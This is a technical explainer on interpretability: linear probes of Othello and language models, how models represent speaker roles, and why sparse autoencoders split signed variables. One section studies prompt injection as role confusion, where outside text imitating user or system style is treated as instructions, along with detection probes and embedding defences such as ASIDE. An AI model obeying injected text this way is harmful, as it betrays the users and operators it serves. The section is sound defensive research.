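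*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same trained network with different labels. Each square was "mine" if its disc belonged to the player about to move, "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, and "empty" if it had no disc. With these labels, linear probes were enough to classify the squares. The table gives the range of error rates across layers.

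| Probe | Labels | Li, Hopkins and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4–23.1% | 25.0–37.8% |
| With a hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 1.7–11.3% | 1.3–36.6% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4–9.1% |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, since the same kind of linear colour probe did worse in the second paper, but relabelling made a far larger difference than that. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that linear probes work with the new labels, with accuracies from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the last.

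### Why the colour code flips at every move

Let $m$ be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let $s$ be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. A disc is black when $ms = +1$ and white when $ms = -1$.

If the network stores $m$ along a direction $u$, a black disc is at $+u$ on black's turns and at $-u$ on white's, and a white disc is the reverse. Over a whole game the two colours have roughly the same mean activation, so a linear probe can barely separate them. This would be true even if the network also stored $s$ along a second direction. In the plane of $m$ and $s$, black discs would be at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and white discs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and no straight line divides those pairs. A hidden layer can in effect multiply $m$ by $s$, which explains why the nonlinear probes succeeded.

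The size of the linear probes' error fits this account. About 53% of the squares in the first study were empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong on half of the remaining 47%, or about 24% of all squares. Linear colour probes had about that error rate, so they were mostly detecting whether a square was occupied.

Truth probes that fail on negated statements have the same problem, because whether the two names match is the product of truth and polarity.

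Storing discs by colour has no advantage under the rules of Othello, which are the same for both players. Legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is and which belong to the opponent, so a network that stores "mine" and "yours" can use the same procedure on every turn.

### Changing the board inside the network

Both groups tested whether the network uses its record of the board by editing the activations and checking whether the predicted moves changed to match. Li, Hopkins and colleagues picked a square and used gradient descent to adjust the activation of the last move until their nonlinear probe classified that square as being in a different state. They repeated this at each layer from the fourth onwards. They then compared the network's top $N$ predictions with the $N$ legal moves on the edited board, and counted the wrong and missing moves.

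In 1,000 positions that legal play can reach, the edited network made 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game can produce, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The second result is more impressive because the network can't have memorised moves for boards that never occur.

Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient descent with a single vector addition. To turn an opponent's disc into the mover's, they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square at every layer. To remove a disc, they added the "empty" direction.

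| Edit | No intervention | Gradient descent on nonlinear probe | Adding a linear probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 errors | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 errors | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Editing too few layers didn't work, possibly because later layers still had access to the unedited board in the rest of the activation.

Both methods change the network's moves, so a successful intervention doesn't show that the labels it uses match the network's own variables. The gradient method can work with colour labels because it computes a new edit for each position. To make a disc black, it can push along $+u$ on black's turn and along $-u$ on white's. A fixed vector works on every turn if it stands for "mine", but a fixed "black" vector would have the wrong sign on half of them.

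Some evidence for the relative code doesn't depend on the probe's labels. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's. These heads switch between odd and even moves as the turn passes.

The network seems to use one two-valued variable for whether a square is occupied and another for whose disc is on it, which has no value when the square is empty. The researchers used the network's weights to compute the vector that first-layer attention heads write when a square has been played. Its cosine with the probe's "empty" direction averaged −0.862 over the 60 playable squares, which suggests that "empty" is less a third category than the opposite of "played". A three-way probe combines the two variables into a single set of three categories.

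### What a failed linear probe may mean

When a nonlinear probe succeeds and a linear one fails, the model may be storing the variable relative to something else in the context. One can test this by guessing the other variable, splitting the data by it, and fitting a linear probe to each part. For example, if the model stores a piece's colour as "mine" or "theirs", a linear colour probe would work on black's turns alone, where "black" and "mine" are the same label. It would also work on white's turns, with the direction reversed. Two accurate probes with a cosine near −1, and a poor one on the pooled data, would be strong evidence of a relative code. If the separate probes also fail, either the guess was wrong or the code is nonlinear.

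One objection is that any code can be made to look linear with enough freedom to choose labels. Nanda and colleagues concede part of this. They imagine a physics model with a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron is nonlinear in distance but linear in squared distance, the quantity used in Newton's law of gravitation. They warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. For Othello, though, the new labels raised a probe's accuracy and also yielded fixed vectors that changed the moves correctly. Arbitrary relabelling would be unlikely to yield such vectors.

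### Relative categories in language models

The closest parallel in a large language model is a study of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues used dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, each with a randomly assigned emotion. For each of 171 emotions, they built four vectors, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn the tokens came from.

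The vector for the assistant's emotion on the assistant's turns was very similar to the vector for the human's emotion on the human's turns. The two vectors for the non-speaker's emotion also resembled each other but were nearly perpendicular to the first pair. Renaming the characters "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave the same pattern. The model therefore appears to store the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion separately, mostly regardless of which one is the human and which is the assistant.

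With this layout, a probe with absolute labels would fail for the same reason as in Othello. Let $p$ be the direction for "the present speaker is happy" and $o$ the direction for "the other speaker is happy". The contrast between a happy assistant and a happy human is $p - o$ on the assistant's turns and $o - p$ on the human's. If both have the same number of tokens, these contrasts cancel, and a linear probe trained on all turns to tell whether the assistant or the human is happy would fail, even though the activations contain the answer at every token.

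Labels can also divide a variable more finely than the model does. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the activations of 25 open-weight models when the same text is placed in an assistant, user or system message. In 13 of them, the user and system activations were close together and the assistant activations were farther away. Edits to the activations also support this grouping. Li, Li and colleagues found the eight directions per layer that best separated assistant from user messages, then replaced the assistant messages' values along those directions with those of user messages. Asked who wrote the text, the models then answered "you" at most 7% of the time in all seven combinations of model and reasoning mode tested, compared with 77% in Qwen3.8-27B without the edit. In the Qwen and gpt-oss models, exchanging the values of user and system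 messages raised the rate by at most 10 percentage points.

A three-way softmax probe could hide this grouping, because it might separate user from system accurately using a small difference. The distances between the class means would reveal the grouping. The experiment can't show that the code is relative, because "mine" and "assistant" are the same label when the model always plays the assistant. In Othello and the emotion study, relative and fixed labels differ because the players or speakers take turns.

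An instruction in the context can reverse a truth probe's scores. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes–no questions, with nothing else in the prompt. The researchers then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, after which the probe scored non-factual answers to new questions higher than factual ones. The probe had apparently learned something closer to whether an answer is the right one to give in the current context, which in an ordinary conversation is the factual one.

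Adding opposite-day prompts to the training data produced a direction that kept its sign when the instruction reversed the answers. The activations therefore also contain something closer to factuality, but the original training data did not distinguish it from the direction the probe found first. The new direction still reversed during longer role-plays. In one, the model's character described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Factual answers to questions about that conversation began to score lower than non-factual ones, while answers to general science questions mostly kept their order. Flipping the probe's sign for the whole conversation would therefore correct its scores on chakras but reverse the order on general science questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum.

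## How do models represent who is speaking?

The software around a chatbot marks each token's role (system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool) with tags, short token sequences that open and close each stretch of text. These roles are mutually exclusive, and researchers can always read a token's true role from the tags.

A model could also learn to recognise roles by their style as well as by the tags, since users tend to ask for things and reasoning often opens with phrases like "The user wants". That would leave it open to prompt injection, because anyone can imitate a style.

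### A probe trained only on tags

A probe trained on ordinary conversations can't show which clue a model relies on. Text in user tags nearly always reads like a user's, so the probe might learn the tag, the style or both. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* avoids this confound by keeping the text constant. For each model, the researchers took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from web pages and other pretraining text, and put every passage in each of the five tags. They trained a softmax probe at each layer to predict the tag from the activations of the passage's tokens, excluding the tag tokens.

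The researchers also had to control for position, because in many models the assistant's answer follows a reasoning block and so starts later than text in other roles. They filled that block with random text and put matching filler before the tags in the other versions. Every version then had the same wording at the same positions, so the probe could learn only the effect of the tag.

They first applied the probe to a two-turn conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, about growing tomatoes. The table shows average scores at the middle layer with the correct tags, with no tags, and with the whole conversation inside user tags.

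| Text and score | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-style text, scored as reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User-style text, scored as user | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant-style text, scored as assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The probe gave the reasoning-style text a user score of only 2% when it was inside user tags. The probe had learned only the effect of tags on neutral text, yet its output varied with style when the tags were missing or wrong.

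This result comes from one conversation with one model, and the model was a favourable choice. The online write-up of *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* reports that every model tested separated user from assistant well, but fewer clearly separated the reasoning role, which gpt-oss-20b did especially well. A broader test used 200 conversations and four models, with each model writing its own replies to real users' messages. It compared conversations in their correct tags with the same conversations placed entirely in tool tags.

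| Model | User-style text in user tags: scored as user | In tool tags: scored as user | In tool tags: scored as tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Assistant-style text was even less affected, and still scored 85–98% as assistant in tool tags.

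Probabilities near 100% make the tags' effect look smaller than it is. If user style adds 4 to the log-odds of "user" over "tool", and the tag adds or subtracts 2, then user-style text scores 99.8% as user in user tags and 88% in tool tags, much like the scores for gpt-oss-20b. Neutral text scores 88% in user tags and 12% in tool tags. A tag can therefore be strong enough to classify neutral text but too weak to outweigh style. The scores moved less in the other three models.

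Rewording experiments suggest that the reasoning score depends on style rather than subject matter. When another model rewrote reasoning-style passages as ordinary prose with the same argument, the score in gpt-oss-20b fell from 79% to 20%. Changing only the clipped sentence structure lowered it to 42%.

Position seems to be the stronger clue for the system role. The researchers removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, correctly tagged, at the hundredth token. The probe gave this prompt a system score of about 5%, while untagged text at the very start scored close to 100%. The high score is hard to interpret, since untagged text is an absent case and a softmax probe has to assign it some role. The low score is more surprising, because the text was a tagged system prompt and the training data had given the probe no reason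 to associate roles with positions.

### One variable or two?

The researchers conclude that tags and style feed the same internal variable or, in geometric terms, that they "project to the same linear direction". On this view, the model merges where text came from with what it sounds like, two things a designer would want to keep apart.

But a probe can respond to both tag and style even if the model also records the tag separately. In a two-coordinate example, a reasoning tag adds (1, 1), a user tag adds (−1, −1), and reasoning style adds (3, 0), so the first coordinate responds to both tag and style and the second to the tag alone. The two coordinates always agree on neutral text, so a difference-in-means probe trained on it weights them equally, and its score is their sum.

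| Text | Tag | Activation | Probe score | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Reasoning | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Neutral | User | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| Reasoning-style | Reasoning | (4, 1) | 5 | 1 |
| Reasoning-style | None | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Reasoning-style | User | (2, −1) | 1 | −1 |

As in gpt-oss-20b, the probe scores all three reasoning-style texts as reasoning, even though the second coordinate gives the correct tag every time. Truth probes trained only on affirmative statements fail in the same way. A five-way softmax makes the problem harder to notice because it cannot give high probability to both "user" and "reasoning" when a text is tagged as user but written like reasoning.

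The results therefore show that the effects of tag and style overlap, but the tag may still have a direction of its own. A better test would train the tag probe on examples that pair every style with every tag. In the example, such a probe would use the second coordinate and ignore the first, because style makes the first unreliable.

Even success on that test might not show that the model itself separates the tag from style. If the model also stores style elsewhere, a linear probe could recover the tag by subtracting style from the shared variable. Style does appear to have its own directions. In a small replication on gpt-oss-20b, posted on LessWrong, Mogford compared activations on reasoning-style passages with those on plainly reworded versions, and found that about 95% of the difference lay outside the probe's role directions. This is unsurprising, since rewording changes many things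 besides the apparent speaker, but it means that the activations probably contain the style information a probe would need for the subtraction.

Experiments that change only the tag give evidence that models use the tag itself. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) puts the same wrong calculation, 5 × 16 = 96, in different roles, and reports that the role affects whether models explicitly flag the error. Li and colleagues also edited the activations. In each layer, they took the eight directions that best separate assistant messages from user messages, and gave a user message the assistant's values along those directions. This made every model they tested, including gpt-oss-20b, more likely to claim that it had written the message, and left answers to unrelated questions intact. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between assistant and user messages was as large in the last third of a message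 as in the first.

This is evidence that models don't ignore tags. It doesn't settle whether tag and style share a variable, because the messages were short, neutral descriptions with no first or second person and no instructions. They had no style to compete with the tag, so the eight directions could belong to a shared variable or to a separate one for the tag. Measuring whether reasoning-style or user-style text also moves activations along those directions would help distinguish the two. The study also didn't include the tool role, which matters most for outside text.

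### Does the role score predict behaviour?

If the probe reads a variable that the model uses, the probe's scores should be related to what the model does. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* reports such a relation in 160 prompts where the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions. The ratio of system to user scores predicted, with an AUROC of 0.74, which instruction gpt-oss-20b would follow, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens.

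In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested a related role score on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. The score was the average probability of "system" over up to 16 tokens sampled from the outside text. For each model, they used 2,000 prompts in which the outside text contained an injected instruction, and another model judged whether each response followed the instruction. They compared these prompts with 1,000 harmless ones in the same template.

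| Comparison (AUROC) | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Injections the model followed, against harmless prompts | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Injections the model did not follow, against the same harmless prompts | 0.631 | 0.757 |
| All injections, against the same harmless prompts | 0.707 | 0.770 |

The first two rows cover different sets of injections. They show that outside text resembled system text more when the model went on to obey it, not that a score fell after a correction or change in the model. The gap is clear for Qwen (0.190 ± 0.022) but small for Gemma (0.046 ± 0.023). Three of the study's five detection methods showed a gap in this direction on both models. The other two, which the researchers had trained to recognise injected prompts or attack-related concepts, did better on the injections that the models did not follow.

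Wording may explain part of the gap, because Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed injections with reworked versions that succeeded. These make up 53 of the 800 successful prompts for Qwen and 234 of the 569 for Gemma. The study's score is also an exploratory adaptation. It measured how much outside text inside a user message resembled system text, whereas the original work on agents measured how much tool text resembled user text. Because the tags never varied, the study can't show whether the tag has its own direction.

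It is also unclear whether the role score reflects a cause of the behaviour or just accompanies it. Mogford steered gpt-oss-20b along the probe's reasoning direction and saw little change in behaviour. But a direction built specifically to change that behaviour also failed, so the test was too weak to count against the role variable. Replacing the activations of the whole passage did change behaviour, but so did a random change of the same size. One of the original paper's authors replied that they had also failed to get robust steering results. They said the probe's directions are downstream measurements of the role variable, not the vector that causes the behaviour.

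### Building the role into the embeddings

Another approach is to give the model a role variable that the text cannot affect. In a standard model, a token has the same input embedding whoever wrote it, so the model must work out the token's role from context. Vocabulary alone is little help. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compared collections of system prompts with 50,000 user messages and found that 61.5–82.3% of the distinct tokens in the prompts also appeared in the messages, depending on the tokenizer.

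*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a learned vector for the role to the embedding of every token:

$$e'_t = e(x_t) + s(r_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the token and $r_t$ its role, such as system, user, data or output. The software supplies $r_t$, so no choice of words can change it. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same formula for five levels of authority in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, together with special tokens that mark where each level starts and ends. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) instead adds the signal to activations inside the model.

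Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate embeddings instead of shifting them. Their method distinguishes two roles: instructions, which the model should carry out, and data, which it should only process. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. For data tokens, the method splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

$$(a, b) \mapsto (-b, a).$$

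The dot product of the old and new pairs is $-ab + ab = 0$, so each token's data embedding is perpendicular to its instruction embedding. The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters. The paper suggests further rotations for more than two roles.

They fine-tuned six base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families on about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples, with no training against attacks. They compared the rotation with segment embeddings and with a standard architecture, which had special tokens around each part and a prompt explaining which part was which. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction when it is in the instruction part but not when it is in the data part.

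Compared with the standard architecture, the rotation raised this score by 12.3 percentage points in Llama 2 7B and 44.1 in Mistral 7B, with gains for the other models in between. Usefulness on ordinary tasks changed little. Segment embeddings brought no consistent improvement. On four benchmarks with instructions embedded in data, the rotation also lowered the average rate at which models followed those instructions, for example from 14.7% to 4.9% on one and from 45% to 36% on another.

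Linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B offer a partial explanation. The test prompts were designed to rule out simple cues such as individual words. With either the rotation or segment embeddings, a probe could tell instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly at the input. With the rotation, accuracy stayed higher than in any other version through the later layers, but with segment embeddings it fell to about the level of the standard model. In the standard model, a probe could separate the two kinds of token reliably only after several layers. Supplying a clean role variable at the input therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will preserve it or act on it.

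Zverev and colleagues also trained a probe for "this is an instruction". In the standard model, it was active on 12% of data tokens and on 39% of the tokens in an instruction placed among the data. With the rotation, these fell to 5% and 15%. The probe may account for some of this drop, because its non-instruction training examples also had rotated embeddings, so it could learn to detect the rotation itself. When the researchers gave only the misplaced instruction ordinary embeddings and left the rest of the data rotated, the model carried it out almost twice as often, a result that doesn't depend on the probe.

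## Why do standard sparse autoencoders split a signed variable in two?

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) partly because they hope to find variables such as truth or role without labels. A standard SAE can add its decoder directions but not subtract them, so if a model stores truth on one signed axis, the SAE seems to need two latents, one for each end. Trained SAEs contain pairs like this. Whether a variable splits depends largely on how often it is absent.

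### Where the non-negativity comes from

Zhu and colleagues derive the standard encoders from an older problem called sparse coding. Given a dictionary $D$ and a bias $b$, the task is to find the latents $z$ that best trade reconstruction error against a penalty $R$:

$$\min_z\ \tfrac12\|h - (Dz + b)\|^2 + \lambda R(z).$$

The proximal gradient method solves this by alternating two steps. It first moves $z$ in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error, which gives a vector of raw scores $u$. It then replaces $u$ with the vector that minimises

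$$\tfrac12\|z - u\|^2 + \lambda R(z),$$

which stays close to $u$ while keeping the penalty low. Starting from $z = 0$ with a step size of 1, the raw scores are $u = D^\top(h - b)$. An SAE encoder carries out both steps once, with learned weights $W$ in place of $D$ and a learned offset $b_e$ in place of $-D^\top b$. Its activation function $\sigma$ is the second step.

In all three standard designs, $R$ combines a sparsity penalty with a rule that no latent may be negative. One can then work out $\sigma$ from the penalty:

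- ReLU penalizes the sum of the latents. For a single latent, the quantity to minimise is $\tfrac12(z-u)^2 + \lambda z$, whose slope is zero at $z = u - \lambda$. If that value is negative, the best allowed choice is 0.
- JumpReLU penalizes the number of active latents. Silencing a latent costs $\tfrac12u^2$ and leaving it at $u$ costs $\lambda$, so it stays on only if $u$ is at least $\sqrt{2\lambda}$.
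- TopK allows at most $k$ active latents, so it keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets any negative ones among them to zero.

The table shows the results of these rules for raw scores of 3, 0.8 and −4, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $k = 2$. In the last column, latents can be negative, but the sparsity penalty still applies.

| Encoder | Latents, none negative | Latents, either sign |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.5, 0.3, 0 | 2.5, 0.3, −3.5 |
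| JumpReLU | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0, −4 |
| TopK | 3, 0.8, 0 | 3, 0, −4 |

Every standard encoder discards the score of −4, even though it has the largest magnitude. Sparsity alone doesn't require discarding negative scores, and removing this rule gives SAEs with negative latents.

The derivation explains the form of the encoder better than it explains a trained SAE, because a single step only approximates the solution and training can produce a $W$ that differs from $D$. But these three functions cannot output negative values, whatever the weights are.

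### When one latent is enough

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a standard SAE must give a signed concept two opposite dictionary directions, but their argument leaves out the bias. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) also leaves it out in claiming that such an SAE "must spend two features on what is geometrically one direction".

Suppose the activation is $h = s\,d$, where $d$ is a unit vector and $s$ is always +1 or −1. Give the SAE a bias of $-d$ and one latent with decoder vector $2d$. The encoder $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(d \cdot h)$ outputs 1 when $s = +1$ and 0 when $s = -1$, so the reconstruction is

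$$-d + 1\cdot 2d = d \qquad\text{or}\qquad -d + 0\cdot 2d = -d.$$

Both reconstructions are exact. If the two values are equally common, the latent is active half the time. With a bias of zero, the SAE would need two latents, and one or the other would be active on every input. The one-latent solution is therefore smaller and sparser.

Now let $s$ also be 0 when the variable does not apply to the input. One latent can still reconstruct all three cases, as long as it can take three values. The table uses decoder vectors of length 1.

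| Dictionary | $s = -1$ | $s = 0$ | $s = +1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias $-d$, one latent along $d$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Bias 0, latents along $d$ and $-d$ | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

Exact reconstruction therefore doesn't require a split even here. The second latent is useful because it lets both latents be zero when the variable is absent.

How much this matters depends on how often the variable is true, false or absent. Suppose one token in a hundred completes a statement that the model marks as true or false, equally often. A single truth latent with the bias at "false" would be active on 99.5% of all tokens, while two opposed latents with the bias at "absent" would together be active on 1%. An SAE trained on ordinary text should therefore split truth in two. An SAE trained only on the last tokens of true and false statements could use one latent, even though the model and its truth axis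 would be the same.

More generally, if the bias is $c\,d$, exact reconstruction requires some latent to be active whenever $s \ne c$, with a total activation of at least $|s - c|$. The average number of active latents is then smallest when $c$ is the most common value of $s$. A ReLU SAE usually penalizes total activation instead, and the average of $|s - c|$ is smallest when $c$ is the median of $s$. If $s$ is +1 and −1 equally often, the average ReLU penalty is the same whether a single latent activates at 2 for one of the values or two latents activate at 1, one for each value.

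Many signed variables are also continuous. If $s$ is normally distributed around the bias, a single latent that covers the whole range has to fire on nearly every token. Two opposed latents that stay off within half a standard deviation of the centre would each fire on about 31% of tokens. A variable that is always present can therefore still be split in two if its values cluster around the centre.

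### The bias can absorb a category

The same algebra applies to exclusive variables. Suppose exactly one of $K$ categories always holds, and category $k$ puts the activation at $v_k$. If the bias is $v_K$ and every other category has a latent with decoder vector $v_k - v_K$, the SAE reconstructs all $K$ categories exactly with $K - 1$ latents, and category $K$ has no latent of its own.

This would mislead anyone searching the dictionary. In an SAE trained only on chat transcripts, the bias could absorb "assistant" if assistant text were the most common. No latent would then fire specifically on the assistant's turns, and they could be identified only by the user, system and tool latents all being inactive. The remaining latents would also look more similar than exclusive categories should. If the $v_k$ are equally far apart, any two of the differences $v_k - v_K$ are 60° apart (cosine +1/2),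 like two language contrasts that start from the same language.

A penalty on the number of active latents is always lowest when the bias absorbs the most common category, but a penalty on total activation is lowest at that bias only if the category is common enough. If the categories are equally far apart and all but the most common are equally frequent, the required share is 50% for two categories, 46% for three and 44% for five. Below that share, the bias that minimises the penalty on total activation lies between the categories, and each category keeps its own latent.

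These results are derived, and the evidence that trained SAEs absorb a category in this way is indirect. The closest evidence comes from *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), which trained an SAE with a single latent on artificial activations containing two perpendicular features. The features were independent, had size 1, and were present 25% and 20% of the time. The latent learned the more common feature, and the bias learned the other at a size of 0.2, its average value.

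Minimising squared error predicts this. If the latent detects feature 1 perfectly, the best bias contains feature 2 scaled by how often feature 2 occurs when feature 1 is absent, which is 0.2 here. The latent's decoder vector should contain feature 2 scaled by how much that frequency changes when feature 1 is present, which is zero for independent features. If exactly one of the two features were always present, the frequency would be 1 without feature 1 and 0 with it, so the bias would be feature 2 and the decoder vector would be feature 1 minus feature 2, as in the derivation.

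But with only one latent, the SAE had no other way to represent feature 2. SAEs with a latent for each feature learned both correctly, even when the features were correlated. In those experiments, both features were sometimes absent at once, so a separate latent for each was also the sparser solution. The case where one category or the other always holds still needs to be tested in an SAE with spare latents.

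### Opposed pairs in trained SAEs

Trained SAEs contain many opposed pairs, mostly among latents that fire unusually often. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (Stolfo, Wu and Sachan, 2025) reported that these latents typically come in nearly antipodal pairs, which together reconstruct one direction. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied them in more detail, mainly in Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. It defines a dense latent as one that is active on more than 10% of tokens.

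Their antipodality score compares a latent with every other latent in the dictionary. Writing $w_i$ for the encoder vector of latent $i$ and $d_i$ for its decoder vector, the score is

$$a_i = \max_{j \neq i}\ \cos(w_i, w_j)\cdot\cos(d_i, d_j).$$

Two cosines of −0.95 give a score of 0.90. Two nearly identical latents would also score high, so Sun and colleagues checked the signs and found that scores approached 1 only when both cosines were close to −1.

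In Gemma 2 2B, most dense latents scored above 0.9, particularly those active on more than 30% of tokens. The same trend appeared at an earlier layer, in a TopK SAE for the same model and in a TopK SAE for GPT-2. This fits the derivation, since neither design allows negative latents.

Dense latents are a small part of the dictionary. At layer 25, Sun and colleagues found 21 dense latents that promote or suppress next tokens beginning with a particular letter. These were 20% of the dense latents, which implies a total of about 105 out of 16,384, or 0.6%. But each dense latent is active on at least a tenth of tokens, so an average token activates ten or more of them.

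The frequent activity of dense latents seems to come from the model's activations rather than from SAE training. The researchers removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations at layer 25 and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. The results were similar for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

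Each pair need not correspond to one variable of the model. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper on the same phenomenon, reports that SAEs trained from different random starting points recover the same dense subspace but not the same latents within it. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because dense latents are active together so often that sparsity hardly favours one set of axes over another, and an SAE can reconstruct the subspace using mixtures of the model's own variables.

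Some pairs have a recognisable signed meaning. The combined activation of one pair closely follows the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, which measures how uncertain that prediction is. Other dense latents track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. To find these, the researchers projected the activation onto the latent's decoder direction and kept the sign, rather than using the latent's own value. This in effect treats the direction as a signed probe and ignores the cut at zero.

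Other pairs seem to have no fixed meaning. For one pair at layer 12, one latent was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer, while in another text the two topics were healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one latent or the other and used a second language model to judge which latent's activating passages the continuation resembled. The result was unclear in 4% of cases when the passages came from the same text, and in 71% when they came from other texts. The researchers think the axis may help the model keep track of which of two current topics is active, whatever they are, but they consider this unproven. They could explain less than half of the dense latents overall.

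The workshop paper also reports that most of these latents have an opposite partner and that the two are never active at the same time. This adds little evidence that a pair represents one signed variable, because it follows from their opposed encoders. If one latent requires $w \cdot h$ to exceed a positive threshold and the other requires $-w \cdot h$ to do so, no activation can satisfy both. A model that stored two unrelated features at opposite ends of one axis, as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did, would produce the same pattern.

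Both papers found that some dense latents also align closely with the SAE's bias. In the one-latent solution above, the decoder vector points directly away from the bias, so a latent that cancels a value absorbed by the bias would show this alignment. But Sun and colleagues plot the absolute cosine, so we can't tell from their plot whether a latent cancels the bias or adds to it.

### Why opposite meanings rarely point in opposite directions

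In Gemma Scope, the latents for opposite concepts such as "happy" and "sad" usually don't have a cosine near −1, as one might expect if signed variables split into antipodal pairs. For 20 pairs of opposite concepts at each of layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the average cosine between the matching latents was close to that of random pairs, for both encoder and decoder vectors. A strong alignment would have been detectable, since the encoder and decoder vectors of a single latent had an average cosine of 0.72 to 0.76.

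Searching the same dictionaries for the most opposed decoder vectors gives pairs with unrelated labels.

| Layer | Cosine | Label of one latent | Label of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.991 | "Great" in phrases or titles | Questions about measurements and conversions |
| 10 | −0.962 | Sports injuries | Celestial bodies and their influence on people |
| 20 | −0.992 | The beginning of a text | Technical jargon and programming terms |
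| 20 | −0.975 | Proper nouns | Structured data, such as JSON |

These cosines are too negative to be explained by chance, even in a large search. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and among all 134 million pairs of 16,384 random directions in that space, the most negative cosine would be only about −0.12.

The two sets of results are compatible because they mostly concern different latents. Concepts like happiness and sadness are absent from most text, so their latents are probably sparse. The most opposed pairs look like the dense pairs of Sun and colleagues, but we can't confirm this from their labels alone.

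The bias can explain why sparse and dense latents behave differently. Suppose happy text lies at $b + e + s$ and sad text at $b + e - s$, where $e$ is what emotional passages share and $s$ is the perpendicular contrast between the two emotions. Measured from the bias, their cosine is

$$\frac{\|e\|^2 - \|s\|^2}{\|e\|^2 + \|s\|^2}.$$

If the part that two opposite classes share is longer than the contrast between them, their cosine is positive. Park's estimate of +0.22 for the cosine between joy and sadness, measured from the average word, would correspond to a contrast about 0.8 times as long as the shared part.

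An SAE could instead use one latent for the shared part $e$ and an antipodal pair for the signed contrast $\pm s$. Happy text would then activate two latents instead of one, and the total activation would be higher because $\|e\| + \|s\|$ is greater than $\|e + s\|$. Penalties on the number of active latents and on total activation therefore both favour including $e$ in each emotion's latent, which makes the two latents less opposed. If the variable were present on every token, $e$ would be constant and the bias could absorb it, leaving only the signed contrast. On this account, opposed latents should be common for variables that are always present and rare for variables that are usually absent, as in Gemma Scope.

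Labels are also a problem, because a language model typically writes them after reading only a few passages that activate the latent most strongly. For a latent active on a third of all tokens, such passages cover a tiny part of what it responds to, and a latent whose meaning changes with the text has no single correct label. The two ends of a real signed axis could easily receive unrelated labels, such as "sports injuries" and "celestial bodies". Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn that the usual average of interpretability over latents can mislead, because it doesn't penalize dictionaries whose high-frequency latents are hard to interpret.

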